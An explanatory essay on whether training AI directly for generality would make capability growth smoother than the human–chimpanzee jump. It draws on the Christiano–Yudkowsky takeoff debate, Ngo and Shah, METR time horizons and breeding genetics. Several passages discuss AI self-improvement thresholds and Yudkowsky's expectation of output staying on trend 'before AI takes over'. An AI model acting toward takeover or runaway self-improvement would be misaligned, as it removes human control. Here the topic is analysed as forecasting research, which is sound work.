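# Would optimising directly for generality change the curve of capability growth that natural selection produced?

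## The question and the concepts it needs

Humans and chimpanzees share a fairly recent ancestor but differ enormously in what they have achieved since. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dated the split between the two lineages to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. The orangutan line had branched off more than 18 million years ago, roughly three times as long ago. Since splitting from chimpanzees, humans have taken up farming, writing and spaceflight, while chimpanzees still live mainly on fruit in the forests and savannas of equatorial Africa.

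The anatomical gap looks modest by comparison. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* puts the human brain at about 86 billion neurons, roughly three times the chimpanzee's estimated 28 billion. According to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, the human cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, has the same layers as that of other great apes. The popular figure of 99 per cent shared DNA can overstate the genetic closeness, because it counts only the stretches that align well between the two species. Yoo and colleagues found that 12.5 to 27.3 per cent of an ape genome did not align one to one, partly because repetitive DNA is hard to align.

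Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) draw opposite lessons from human evolution. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on how abruptly AI might advance, gives the usual argument for a sudden jump in capability. Ancestors no more capable than today's chimpanzees evolved into creatures with language, art and science in a geologically short time. If a modest change to an ape did that, a modest change to an AI system might do it too. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects no such jump, argued that evolution selected chimpanzees mostly for things other than technology, science and accumulating culture, and that its target shifted over time, whereas AI developers will aim for usefulness. Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, named this the changing selection pressures argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, grants that aiming for generality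 would alter the curve somewhat but doubts that it would remove the jump. They disagree about whether and how optimising directly for generality would change the curve of capability growth that natural selection produced.

### Targets and by-products

Suppose a courier company keeps only the bicycle riders who deliver the most parcels per shift. Parcels per shift is its target, the quantity that determines which variants a process keeps. After some years, the remaining riders will probably also be better than the average office worker at running, moving furniture and learning to row. This all-round fitness is a small case of generality, which is the range of different tasks, including unfamiliar ones, that a system can do or learn to do. It is by-product generality because the company never measured it. A decathlon coach who picks athletes by their total score over ten events comes closer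 to direct optimisation, where the target is performance across many tasks.

Parcels per shift should rise gradually from year to year, because the company acts on every small difference between riders. It doesn't act on differences in rowing, so the riders' rowing could stay flat for a decade and then jump in the year the company switches to heavy cargo bikes, which require strong backs. But rowing could also improve steadily if the same muscles serve both activities. The outcome depends on how closely the two abilities are correlated, and we can't infer that from rowing being a by-product.

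### Natural selection and gradient descent

Natural selection works on populations in which organisms vary and pass some of their differences on to their offspring. Variants that leave more surviving descendants become more common. Selection therefore favours reproductive fitness, which is always relative to a particular environment and particular rivals. A mutation that gave an ape a talent for algebra would spread if it also helped its bearers to find food, win allies or raise young, but the talent alone would not make it spread.

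Gradient descent is the standard way of training a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values called parameters. The training program runs the network on a batch of examples and computes a loss, a single number that measures how bad the outputs were by a standard the developers chose. It then works out which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss, and changes them all slightly. The update is θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old), where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and ∇L for its slope with respect to each parameter, and η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this many thousands of times.

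Natural selection and gradient descent both keep what scores well, although that description fits gradient descent more loosely. Selection tries out random variants and loses most of them, whereas gradient descent calculates which change would help and carries a single set of parameters forward. Neither responds to an ability that makes no difference to the score. Humans also learn during their lives, which adds a second, much faster process on top of selection. Some writers expect AI training to produce a similar fast inner learner, and a sudden gain in capability as a result. Pope rejects that inference in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The inference is separate from the argument about targets.

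Developers mostly train language models in two stages. Pretraining adjusts the network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. Its target is prediction error, so abilities such as translation and arithmetic arise because they help with prediction. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earned a high reward more likely. The reward may come from a human rater, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

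Pretraining and reinforcement learning each fall somewhere between optimising directly for generality and producing it as a by-product. The pretraining loss does not explicitly reward generality, but it is close to an average over many tasks because the text covers every subject. Reinforcement learning on programming problems alone rewards useful work directly, but it targets a narrower range of tasks.

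### Why a curve needs two axes

A capability curve plots some measure of ability against time, generations, computing power or effort. Its shape depends on the choice of both axes, and changing either can turn a curve that bends sharply upward into a straight line.

The shape of a capability curve depends on what capability is plotted against. For example, METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, publishes a time horizon for AI systems, which is how long a skilled human needs for the software tasks that a system completes half the time. This horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Suppose that a horizon starts at one minute and doubles exactly every seven months. It reaches 16 minutes after 28 months, gaining one minute in the first seven months and eight in the last seven, so its plot against time bends sharply upwards. Now suppose that the computing power spent on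 research and training (compute) also doubles every seven months, from one unit to 16. Each extra unit of compute then goes with one extra minute of horizon, so the plot against compute is a straight line.

If the horizon H doubles every seven months and compute C doubles every d months, then H = H₀ · (C/C₀)^(d/7), where H₀ and C₀ are the starting values. This is a power law, which becomes a straight line when d equals seven. The real case seems to be close to that. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) found in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that OpenAI's compute and the horizon of its models grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025.

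Two quantities can rise together without either causing the other, so Whitfill and colleagues add a causal model. In it, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and algorithms improve through experiments, which also use compute. Halving the growth rate of compute in this model therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. The curve of the horizon against time would flatten, but the curve against compute would not change.

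They checked one prediction of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share a training method and differ mainly in compute. On logarithmic scales, a single slope fitted both families well and accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation within them. The line levelled off somewhat at the top, however, and they do not regard the result as decisive. The model also assumes that progress in algorithms is always limited by compute rather than research labour. If AI systems began to speed up AI research through better software alone, the model would no longer apply.

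The choice of vertical axis affects the curve just as much. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. They found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A system's time horizon could rise quickly through the easier range with only a small gain in underlying ability. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

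Economic measures distort in the other direction. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else, and points out that gradual technical progress may hardly show in total output until late. Suppose the AI-driven part starts at 0.1 per cent of the economy and doubles every year while the rest stands still. Total output grows by 0.1 per cent in the first year and by about a third in the tenth, even though the AI-driven part grows at the same rate throughout.

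The curve of capability growth in apes depends on what its axes measure. If the vertical axis measures neurons, humans have about three times as many as chimpanzees. If it measures machines built or diseases cured, the chimpanzee figure is about zero, so there is hardly a ratio to calculate. The horizontal axis could measure years or generations (six million years is about 240,000 generations of 25 years), and neither converts in any obvious way into units of compute.

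### Faster, smoother, earlier

The claim that direct optimisation would "change the curve" can mean that growth would be faster, be smoother or start earlier. Growth is faster if ability rises more per year, or per unit of whatever is on the horizontal axis. It is smoother if ability stays close to its past trend, without sudden jumps. It starts earlier if a given level of ability appears sooner, in a smaller brain, or with less compute. People often treat these as the same claim, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

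Smooth growth can be very fast. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is barely higher or lower than the point a millimetre away. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted growth without any jump, but with only about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

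Starting earlier can even mean growing more slowly. If two research programmes reach human-level ability in the same year, but one produced its first useful systems twenty years earlier and the other only two years earlier, the programme that started first improved more slowly.

The best-known reply to the chimpanzee comparison is partly a claim of this kind. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, sets it out in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence). If evolution was not optimising for the things humans are good at, a process that did optimise for them could probably make agents with chimpanzee-sized brains that were humanlike but somewhat worse than humans. Humanlike ability would then start at a smaller brain size. The curve of ability against brain size would probably also look smoother, because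 it would include intermediate cases between the chimpanzee and the human. The reply has no bearing on how many years the growth in ability would take.

In real data, a jump and a change of speed can be hard to tell apart. The Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt was far taller than expected from the earlier trend in building heights. *I. The search for discontinuities* treats it as the first point in a period of faster growth, because taller pyramids followed. Nobody then built anything taller than the tallest of these for nearly four thousand years. An observer who had only the Djoser point could not have known whether it was a single jump or the start of faster growth.

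### Measuring a jump

"Smoother" needs a measure, and AI Impacts supplies one. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have predicted, and sizes it by how many years early the progress came. For a trend that rises in a straight line the calculation is:

size = (new value − last value) ÷ previous yearly progress − years elapsed

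Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large. A rise in computer chess ratings in 2007, equal to a bit over five years of progress, falls below both thresholds.

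Two rules in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* limit what counts as a discontinuity. The formula subtracts elapsed time, so a century of stagnation followed by a sudden century's worth of progress does not count. A data point also needs at least two earlier points, because otherwise there is no trend for it to break. AI Impacts separately sets aside cases where a measure goes from zero to a positive number, since any such increase would be infinitely large.

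The size of a jump also depends on the curve the researcher draws through the earlier points. For the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest class of warship between 1637 and 1876, AI Impacts counted eleven moderate discontinuities when it treated progress as linear or exponential. When it used a hyperbolic curve, on which the growth rate keeps rising, it found none larger than ten years' worth of progress.

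The threshold for a discontinuity is harder to reach when the trend is already steep. If METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings, or a factor of roughly 145,000. A single release would have to exceed the trend by that factor to count as even a moderate discontinuity, so an AI system could shock all its users without counting as one.

The human case fits the definition badly. Chimpanzees are living cousins that have been evolving for just as long as humans, so they are not an earlier point on the human curve. They stand in for a common ancestor of which nobody has found a confirmed fossil. If the measure is science or engineering, it starts from zero, a case that AI Impacts leaves out. A proper test needs a quantity that researchers can measure in a series of extinct ancestors, such as braincase volume, and an argument that this quantity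 tracks general ability.

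## The argument that evolution was not selecting for generality

Christiano published the argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, and *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes its central passage at length. The essay argues that AI will transform the world gradually. By this Christiano means that world economic output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Ngo points out that even this would be much faster than mainstream forecasts. The chimpanzee comparison is a counterexample to the gradual view, and Christiano tried to show that it is weaker evidence than it looks.

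### Christiano's premises

Christiano's first premise is that a chimpanzee leaves more offspring if it finds ripe fruit, avoids leopards and keeps its allies, while understanding toolmaking slightly better adds little. He accepts that the skills selection favoured in chimpanzees overlap with those behind technology, science and culture, since otherwise natural selection would never have produced humans. But if the overlap is small, we shouldn't be surprised that some simple change would make chimpanzees much better at science, or that they never acquired that change.

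What selection favours can also shift quickly. In a group of apes, a few individuals might be able to copy a neighbour's way of cracking nuts. While there is only one technique worth copying, this ability brings almost no advantage. Once there are twenty, good copiers eat better than bad ones, and the ability starts to spread. Copying ability would therefore barely change for a long time and then rise steeply. Christiano expects nothing comparable in AI projects, because developers will want useful systems throughout. He accepts that gradient descent often switches to improving a new skill partway through a single training run, but denies that the field as a whole behaves this way.

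Ngo looked for other cases in which evolution plausibly missed an important leap for a long time. He suggests the origin of multicellular life and the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms about 540 million years ago. He also considers invasive species and runaway sexual selection, which is usually credited with the peacock's tail. He thinks these two are better described as changes in the objective than as a species quickly becoming fitter in a fixed environment. They are therefore better examples of the shift that Christiano describes than of a missed leap.

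Christiano gives two answers to the objection that selection always favours fitness and that humans, having taken over the world, are extremely fit. First, natural selection has no foresight, so it cannot favour a skill today for its value to descendants a thousand generations later. Second, it acts mostly on individuals, whereas intelligence mostly benefits groups. An ape that shows its neighbours how to make a better spear helps the whole group, including its own rivals, and gains little from it.

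These points lead to the general claim that a process improves smoothly on the measure it selects for but can change very abruptly on others, as in the courier company example. Christiano therefore expects the usefulness of AI systems to grow much more steadily than usefulness grew in the human lineage.

The general claim has exceptions. AI Impacts had verified around five cases in which a technology gained more than about ten years' worth of progress at once on a measure that people cared about. It regards such cases as rare, which supports Christiano, but they show that aiming at something doesn't guarantee smooth progress towards it.

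Christiano concludes only that the human case is weak evidence about AI. He adds that the prior probability of his story limits how far the human case should change anyone's mind. Let p be the probability, judged before considering the evidence from apes, that selection was favouring the wrong things in a way that would produce a jump even if intelligence is an ordinary ability. The probability of a jump is then at least p if intelligence is ordinary, and at most 1 if intelligence is inherently jumpy. By Bayes' rule, observing the jump can therefore multiply the odds that intelligence is inherently jumpy by at most 1/p.

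Suppose someone initially gives the story odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 10 per cent. If p is 0.5, the human case can raise the odds to at most 2 to 9, or about 18 per cent. If p is 0.1, it can raise them to at most 10 to 9, or about 53 per cent. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how plausible the story was in advance. Yudkowsky objects that a theory which explains away the few contrary data points often deserves a low prior.

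### Human-like minds in smaller brains

Christiano explains how humans could have jumped ahead on abilities that selection had not favoured. AI Impacts goes further and doubts that they jumped ahead on what selection *had* favoured, which it describes as the short-term ability to prosper physically and socially. By that standard, AI Impacts considers it quite unclear that humans surpass earlier hominids (the family of great apes and humans) by more than those hominids surpassed less optimised animals.

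AI Impacts' argument implies that optimising a chimpanzee-sized brain for human-like success should make it human-like but somewhat worse, and we could test this. The argument would gain support if direct optimisation produced a mediocre engineer with a brain that size, and lose support if doing so took a brain nearly as large as a human's. Christiano made a similar suggestion in an interview. He thought it quite conceivable that a brain only as smart as a crow's, but designed for science and engineering, would far outperform humans at both. An artificial neural network is the obvious subject for such a test, although it is hard to say when a network is as large as a chimpanzee's brain.

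AI Impacts responds similarly to a related argument about size. If a somewhat larger brain made humans vastly more impressive than apes, then simply adding hardware to an AI system might bring a similar leap. But if extra hardware is a cheap way to get large gains, developers should already be using a great deal of it by the time they approach human-level ability, so a leap could happen only if the opportunity appeared suddenly. This reply also relies on direct optimisation, since it assumes that developers adopt cheap improvements as they find them. Natural selection could favour a larger brain only when its benefits to reproduction outweighed the burden of finding the extra food it required.

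The group says it could change its mind depending on whether individual humans are radically superior to apes on particular measures of cognition, whether selection might have indirectly favoured the abilities measured, and how much of human success comes from individual ability and how much from sharing innovations across a population. If humans are radically better at something that selection had also favoured in apes, the claim that the jump occurred in abilities that selection was not favouring would be much weaker.

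### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied in September 2021 with a commentary on Christiano's essay, followed by a debate with him, published together as a transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano had written that chimpanzees are nearly useless because nothing optimised them to be useful, but Yudkowsky thinks the reason is that they are not general. Building a nuclear power plant takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that our ancestors never practised, and natural selection could not have trained an animal in each of these separately. Humans built such plants with brains that selection had shaped for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting one another. They added inventions such as writing and science, which could spread very fast by evolutionary standards because they needed no new brain.

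Yudkowsky accepts much of Christiano's description. He agrees that neither humans nor chimpanzees evolved under selection for generality as such, and says we should therefore expect the curve to look "at least somewhat different" when developers optimise for it. He also expects developers to build AGI on purpose rather than stumble on it while pursuing something else. But he objects that Christiano infers smooth progress from the fact that evolution had a different target, without showing what the new curve looks like.

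He contrasts this with his earlier report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which he describes as taking a historical observation and working out what lower bound it puts on the curve relating what goes into cognition to what comes out. For hominids, the reasoning is roughly that the ancestral ape's genes had spread because they helped with an ape's life. Natural selection then added only a few more, and the resulting creature could handle an enormous range of new domains. A small change to such a design must therefore be able to open up many domains at once, whether or not natural selection was aiming at them.

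This is a good argument that a small change to a mind can sometimes produce a large jump in ability, provided that the change responsible in our case was in individual brains rather than in how apes learn from one another. It doesn't show that every route to human-level ability includes such a jump. Yudkowsky accepts that some other cognitive technology might take a more gradual route. He says that gradient descent already goes somewhat further in that direction than evolution did, at least when it trains large stacks of transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. But he disputes that we should treat the gradual route as the default.

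Yudkowsky also finds it very plausible that generality will first arrive in a system simpler than a chimpanzee's brain. Christiano had argued that if generality is very valuable, designers will accept higher costs and lower speed to get it as soon as they can, so the first general systems will be weak. Yudkowsky replies that getting generality earlier does not mean capability will grow more smoothly. Once somebody has a weak general system, they may give it a hundred times more compute. They could do so by buying more processors, whereas human ancestors had to wait for larger brains to evolve. The system may also have powers that early humans lacked, such as exact arithmetic, access to its own code, or the ability to become superhuman at the board game Go after a day of playing against itself.

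Yudkowsky's favourite analogy is the nuclear pile, an early reactor in which each free neutron causes on average k new ones. If k is 0.999, one starting neutron leads to about 1,000 neutrons in total before the chain dies out, since 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k). Raising k by 0.2 per cent, to 1.001, makes the expected number grow without limit, doubling about every 693 generations. Yudkowsky expects a similar threshold where AI systems become good enough at improving AI systems. He points out that a nearly critical pile existed before the first critical one, but only about an hour earlier.

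Christiano accepts that this kind of feedback will occur but expects it to build up over years. He argues that if some system can improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier system could have done it in a month and would have set off the process first. He imagines AI making AI research twice as fast, then doubling the speed again after six months and again three months after that. The analogy doesn't show which of them is right, because the time a nuclear pile takes to go from "nearly critical" to "critical" depends on how quickly the engineers add fuel. The equivalent for AI is how quickly developers improve their systems as they approach the threshold, which is what Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about.

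### Shallow generality and the scaling curve

By 2021 developers had begun to aim at generality, and Yudkowsky discussed two of the results. DeepMind's MuZero taught itself board games and Atari video games without being given the rules, and OpenAI's GPT-3 was a language model. He called their generality weirdly shallow. In his view, neither was as smart or as deeply general as a chimpanzee, but MuZero was better than a chimpanzee at many Atari games, and GPT-3 was better at a wide range of problems posed as text. They were in a sense more general than an animal at a similar stage of cognitive evolution would be, because gradient descent can absorb shallow patterns from far more data than any animal encounters.

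On this reading, Christiano was partly right, since optimising for breadth did produce breadth earlier than evolution did. But the reading also distinguishes shallow generality, which covers many domains by memorising patterns in each, from deep generality, which carries over to domains with no training data. Yudkowsky thinks that human brains contain a core of deep generality, and that progress on the shallow kind is little help in predicting when AI will acquire that core. A sceptic would want a way to tell the two kinds apart before then.

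Christiano asked whether scaling curves, which plot a measure such as training loss against the size of the model, would look distinctive when a model reached the "real core of generality". Yudkowsky asked in reply whether such graphs would jump in an interesting way at the point where researchers introduced transformers. Christiano thought not, though he had only one good graph in mind. He said that transformers had helped significantly, but not hugely compared with continuing to make models larger, and that they had arrived before people began testing models on the tasks where transformers help most. Yudkowsky then said that it "would not terribly contradict" his view if the decisive technology made no big jump on existing tasks, but generalised to less popular tasks and improved much faster on those.

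That answer makes his view hard to test with loss curves, because a smooth curve is compatible with it. It also brings him surprisingly close to Christiano's rule that the measure developers optimise moves smoothly while other measures may leap. Both men could feel they had expected a steadily falling loss and a sudden new ability on some neglected task. They differ on how much the neglected tasks matter. Christiano expects developers to be working on nearly everything valuable, so a leap on the remaining tasks changes little. Yudkowsky thinks the neglected tasks could include the ones that decide the outcome.

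### Ngo's two questions

In 2020, a year before that debate, Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* split Christiano's argument into two questions and gave rough probabilities for both. The first was whether there are simple changes to chimpanzees, or other animals, that would make them much better at accumulating culture, which Ngo thought 50 per cent likely. The second was whether humans will continually pursue all simple yet powerful changes to their AI systems, which he thought 30 per cent likely. He chose culture rather than science because building on other people's knowledge is central to intellectual work, and because it is much clearer what a primitive form of culture would look like than a primitive form of science.

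Ngo thinks chimpanzees have fairly good general cognitive skills, such as memory and abstraction, and fairly good social skills, such as recognising faces and reading emotions. But they lack the cultural skills of language, imitation and teaching. An inability to form words can't be the whole obstacle to language, since parrots can form words and have no primitive language either. Ngo considers three explanations for why other species never developed cultural skills, and estimates how likely each is to be the most important.

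He gives 40 per cent to the idea that cultural skills are not very useful to an animal whose other skills are far below human level. If each learner copies a technique from the last and gets it right 90 per cent of the time, the technique lasts for about 10 learners, compared with about 20 at 95 per cent. So as an animal slowly gets better at copying, culture could become much more valuable to it over a short stretch of improvement.

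Ngo gives 45 per cent to the explanation that cultural skills would have been useful but selection did not favour them directly, which fits Christiano's argument. Language is useless to a speaker without listeners, and listeners must worry about lies. But Ngo notes that many altruistic behaviours have overcome similar obstacles, perhaps by starting among close relatives, and he finds it hard to see why useful culture would not have done so too. He still rates the explanation highly because he can imagine chimpanzees acquiring useful cultural skills after a few thousand years of strong artificial selection.

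The remaining 15 per cent goes to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex to evolve without strong general and social skills already in place. A human infant's ability to learn a language might be one such skill.

Ngo says these estimates are guesses. Only the 45 per cent explanation implies that a different target would have removed the jump. In the other two, which total 55 per cent, culture becomes valuable or attainable only after other abilities have passed a certain level, so a breeder selecting for culture from the beginning would still have waited a long time and then seen it arrive quickly.

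The second question is whether AI researchers are likely to overlook something simple, as natural selection may have done for millions of years. If they are, Christiano's argument fails. Ngo points out that the field dismissed the potential of neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early type of network in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. He also suspects that we would not have predicted huge gains in fitness from cultural learning in chimpanzees before seeing any example of it.

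An overlooked idea might matter more in AI than elsewhere because compute keeps growing in the meantime. Ngo distinguished two cases. If ideas and compute can substitute for each other, steady growth in compute keeps progress smooth even when ideas arrive unevenly. If they multiply each other's effects, an idea that arrives late is applied with much more compute and may cause a much bigger jump in capability. He leaned towards the second case for current methods but was very uncertain.

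Whether the jump is bigger depends on how the idea affects usefulness. Suppose usefulness equals A × C, where C is compute and A is the quality of the ideas. Doubling A is then always worth one doubling of C, so a late discovery is worth no more years of progress than an early one. But suppose an idea changes usefulness from the square root of C to C itself. If it arrives when C is 100, usefulness rises from 10 to 100, which would have taken about seven doublings of compute under the old method. If it arrives when C is 10,000, usefulness rises from 100 to 10,000, which would have taken about thirteen. Ngo's worry therefore applies mainly to ideas that change how much a system gains from further compute.

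Developers may also want generality but fail to optimise for it directly. They choose what to train on, but an optimiser such as gradient descent determines nearly all the details of the system, and they can't always specify the ability they want. Ngo calls this problem "capabilities misspecification". A team that wants an AI to do good science has no simple way to score good science, so it might train the system on the most easily measured tasks that seem to need intelligence, and hope that the skills transfer to science. He gives GPT-3 as an example. The generality of such a system would again be a by-product, and the developers' intentions would do little to prevent a jump in capability.

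Christiano would probably answer that this happens in individual training runs but has not so far mattered for the field as a whole. If one team's proxy leaves out something valuable, another team can notice and train for it. Ngo accepts that this may describe the past, but expects such mismatches to cause more trouble as systems generalise in ways their makers understand less well. He also gives a reason to expect smooth progress regardless of the optimisation target. People can fill the gaps in an AI system's abilities, so a system that does half a job well is already useful, whereas an animal has to do everything it needs to survive.

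### Breeding monkeys for civilisation

One reader of Ngo's essay combined the two estimates. If Christiano's argument requires a yes to both questions, and the answers are independent, it has a 15 per cent chance of holding (0.5 × 0.3). The reader asked why Ngo had then moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff. Ngo replied that after several rounds of objection and reply, he was no longer confident that they were arguing about the right thing. He also said that they had left out most of the relevant considerations.

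Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the first question was the wrong one to ask. He wrote that there were obviously simple changes that made chimpanzee-like animals much better at accumulating culture, because otherwise humans could hardly have evolved. Answering yes could even support the other side, since the usual argument for a sudden jump in AI relies on such a change. Ngo then narrowed "simple" to mean a change that moderate selection specifically for early forms of culture could produce in, say, 100,000 years.

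Ngo also offered a thought experiment in which somebody breeds monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation, keeping in each generation those that seem to have come furthest, until the monkeys build one. He chose monkeys because chimpanzees might already have evolved to a point from which a sharp jump was unavoidable. He asked whether the monkeys' progress would be much more continuous than humans' progress was, or fairly similar, and leaned slightly towards "fairly similar". Shah expected it to be much more continuous, as long as the breeder could also reward early signs of intelligence and culture.

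To explain why, Shah compared evolution to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra late, in order to understand general relativity. Thanks to years of physics, the student learns it far faster than a beginner would. A graph of the student's ability would show a sudden leap in algebra but not in physics. The leap appears because the student hadn't been studying algebra before, not because they made a mistake or took a strange path. Shah argued that natural selection, similarly, was not selecting for culture or intelligence, whereas AI developers will select for them. He would expect continuous progress even if the developers were no better at optimising than evolution is, provided they kept judging their systems by usefulness.

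Ngo thought that this was largely a difference of framing. Culture turned out to be very good for fitness, so one can say either that evolution was not optimising for culture or that it was optimising for fitness badly. Shah accepted that both descriptions were possible but considered the second a poor guide to what human developers will do. He suspected that the real disagreement was about whether a monkey with slightly more culture than its neighbours would have more offspring. If not, what evolution was selecting for explains why culture was absent for so long. But if the monkey would have more offspring, selection was already favouring culture, and the long absence needs another explanation.

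Shah's answer depends on rewarding early signs of the desired ability. If the breeder scored only progress towards a civilisation, every monkey in the first generation would score zero, and the breeder would have no basis for choosing between them. The breeder has to reward something that appears earlier, such as copying a neighbour or solving a puzzle box, and has to be right that it leads towards civilisation. Rewarding the wrong behaviour could produce generations of monkeys that excel only at puzzle boxes. This is capabilities misspecification again, so Shah's answer holds only as far as the breeder, or the AI developer, can recognise the early stages of the ability they want.

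### Where the predictions differ

Christiano's view rules out more than Yudkowsky's does. It implies that AI systems will become useful gradually, one industry at a time, that their effects will show up in world output well before the most powerful systems arrive, and that any system able to transform the world will have had slightly weaker predecessors that were already very valuable. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, so a single large jump would not show that he had been unreasonable, but a general pattern of products going from worthless to enormously valuable in one step would.

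Yudkowsky expects no four-year doubling of world output before AI takes over. He thinks output could stay close to its trend until then, partly because regulation keeps useful inventions off the market. He also thinks the decisive system could be an odd prototype unlike any profitable product. He and Christiano argued over this about a week after their first debate. Christiano argued that small ideas that have a big impact without much further work are rare in fields as heavily searched as machine learning or semiconductors. Yudkowsky thought many important inventions had come from places where few people were looking, and cited the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first atomic pile.

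Christiano and Yudkowsky found it difficult to turn this into a bet, because most of Yudkowsky's firm predictions are about the very end, when it would be too late to collect. Christiano expected income from Codex, OpenAI's early programming assistant, to follow a smooth exponential. Yudkowsky would have bet on something jumpier if he bet at all, but said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two. He would also have been only mildly surprised to see AI become a big deal within ten years without anything like a core of generality.

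A general system with a brain simpler than a chimpanzee's would not settle the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky, because both expect such a system. Its later development would be better evidence. Christiano's account of the ape case would look much stronger if the system's successors became useful gradually, each a little better than the last at work that people pay for. Yudkowsky's account would look much stronger if one modest change to the system opened up a wide range of tasks that nobody had trained it on, including tasks that many companies had been working hard to automate.

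## Models of how the target of optimisation shapes the curve

Christiano and Yudkowsky agree that natural selection was not aiming at general ability, but they draw opposite conclusions about a process that does aim at it. Small models help because writing one down requires stating what ability depends on and which changes the process keeps. The model of correlated traits below is standard quantitative genetics, the mathematics that breeders use to predict how fast a trait will change. The models of a neglected component, a threshold and a misleading target are illustrations made for this text, with numbers chosen to be easy to check by hand, not fitted to data on apes or AI systems.

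### Correlated traits

Suppose a breeder wants animals that are good at a wide range of puzzles but selects only for finding food. Puzzle-solving will still improve if some of the genes that help animals find food also help them solve puzzles. Walsh (2023), in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, derives how fast it will improve.

If the breeder selected for puzzle-solving directly, the average score would rise in each generation by

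R = i · h_Y² · σ_Y

Here σ_Y is the standard deviation of the puzzle scores, a measure of how widely they spread. The selection intensity, i, is how many standard deviations the chosen parents score above the average. The heritability, h_Y², is the share of the variation in scores due to genetic differences that parents reliably pass on.

If the breeder selects for finding food instead, the genetic values for that trait rise by i · h_X of their own standard deviations. The genetic correlation, r, converts this into puzzle-solving: for each genetic standard deviation gained in X, Y gains r of its own. One genetic standard deviation of Y equals h_Y · σ_Y, so the correlated response is

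CR = i · h_X · r · h_Y · σ_Y

Dividing the correlated response by the direct one, at equal selection intensity, leaves

CR ÷ R = r · h_X ÷ h_Y

With r = 0.3, h_X = 0.6 and h_Y = 0.5, the ratio is 0.36, so indirect selection is 36 per cent as fast as direct selection. If the standard deviation is 10 points and the selection intensity is 1, direct selection adds 25 points in ten generations and indirect selection adds nine. Indirect selection needs about 28 generations to add 25 points. As long as r and the heritabilities stay constant, both curves are straight lines, and changing the target changes only their slope.

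Selecting for a correlated trait can improve the target trait faster than selecting for the target itself. The School of Environment and Rural Science's lecture slides, *Genetic Correlation*, describe a breeder who wants heavier Atlantic salmon. If heritability is 0.09 for weight and 0.16 for length, and the genetic correlation between them is 0.95, selecting for length increases weight 27 per cent faster than selecting for weight does. If the heritability of weight is 0.39 instead, selecting for length increases weight 39 per cent more slowly. If the heritability of weight stays at 0.09 but the correlation is only 0.15, it does so 80 per cent more slowly.

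Indirect selection is faster than direct selection when the proxy is closely related to the goal and the goal is hard to measure. In *Nitrogen use efficiency in bread wheat*, selecting well-fertilised plants for one trait should improve that trait in poorly fertilised plants 18 per cent faster than selecting the poorly fertilised plants themselves. This is mainly because the trait is much less heritable under poor fertilisation. *Development of whole‐genome prediction models to increase the rate of genetic gain*, a study of wheatgrass breeding, adjusts the ratio of indirect to direct gain for the number of years each breeding cycle takes. A proxy that achieves 36 per cent of the direct gain per cycle would slightly outpace direct selection if its cycles took a third as long.

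General ability is plausibly hard to measure. A developer with a slow, noisy test of it might improve it faster by training on a closely related goal that can be measured precisely. This weakens the assumption that direct optimisation must bring general ability sooner, though the ratio applies to breeding populations, not to gradient descent.

The correlation in the formula is the genetic one, which can differ from the correlation we observe. Walsh imagines choosing parents that are 10 units above average on one trait and, because the traits are correlated, 5 units above average on another. The second trait's average could rise, fall or stay the same in the next generation, depending on the genetic correlation. Even if its heritability is 0.3, we can't assume a rise of 1.5 units (0.3 × 5). If the best foragers in a troop of apes solve the most puzzles only because they eat well, selecting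 the best foragers won't improve their descendants' puzzle-solving.

We also can't infer the target of selection from which traits increased. In another of Walsh's examples, the protein content of the selected parents is above average even though selection was acting to reduce it, because selection on other traits raised it. Similarly, the growth of an ability in the human lineage doesn't prove that selection favoured that ability.

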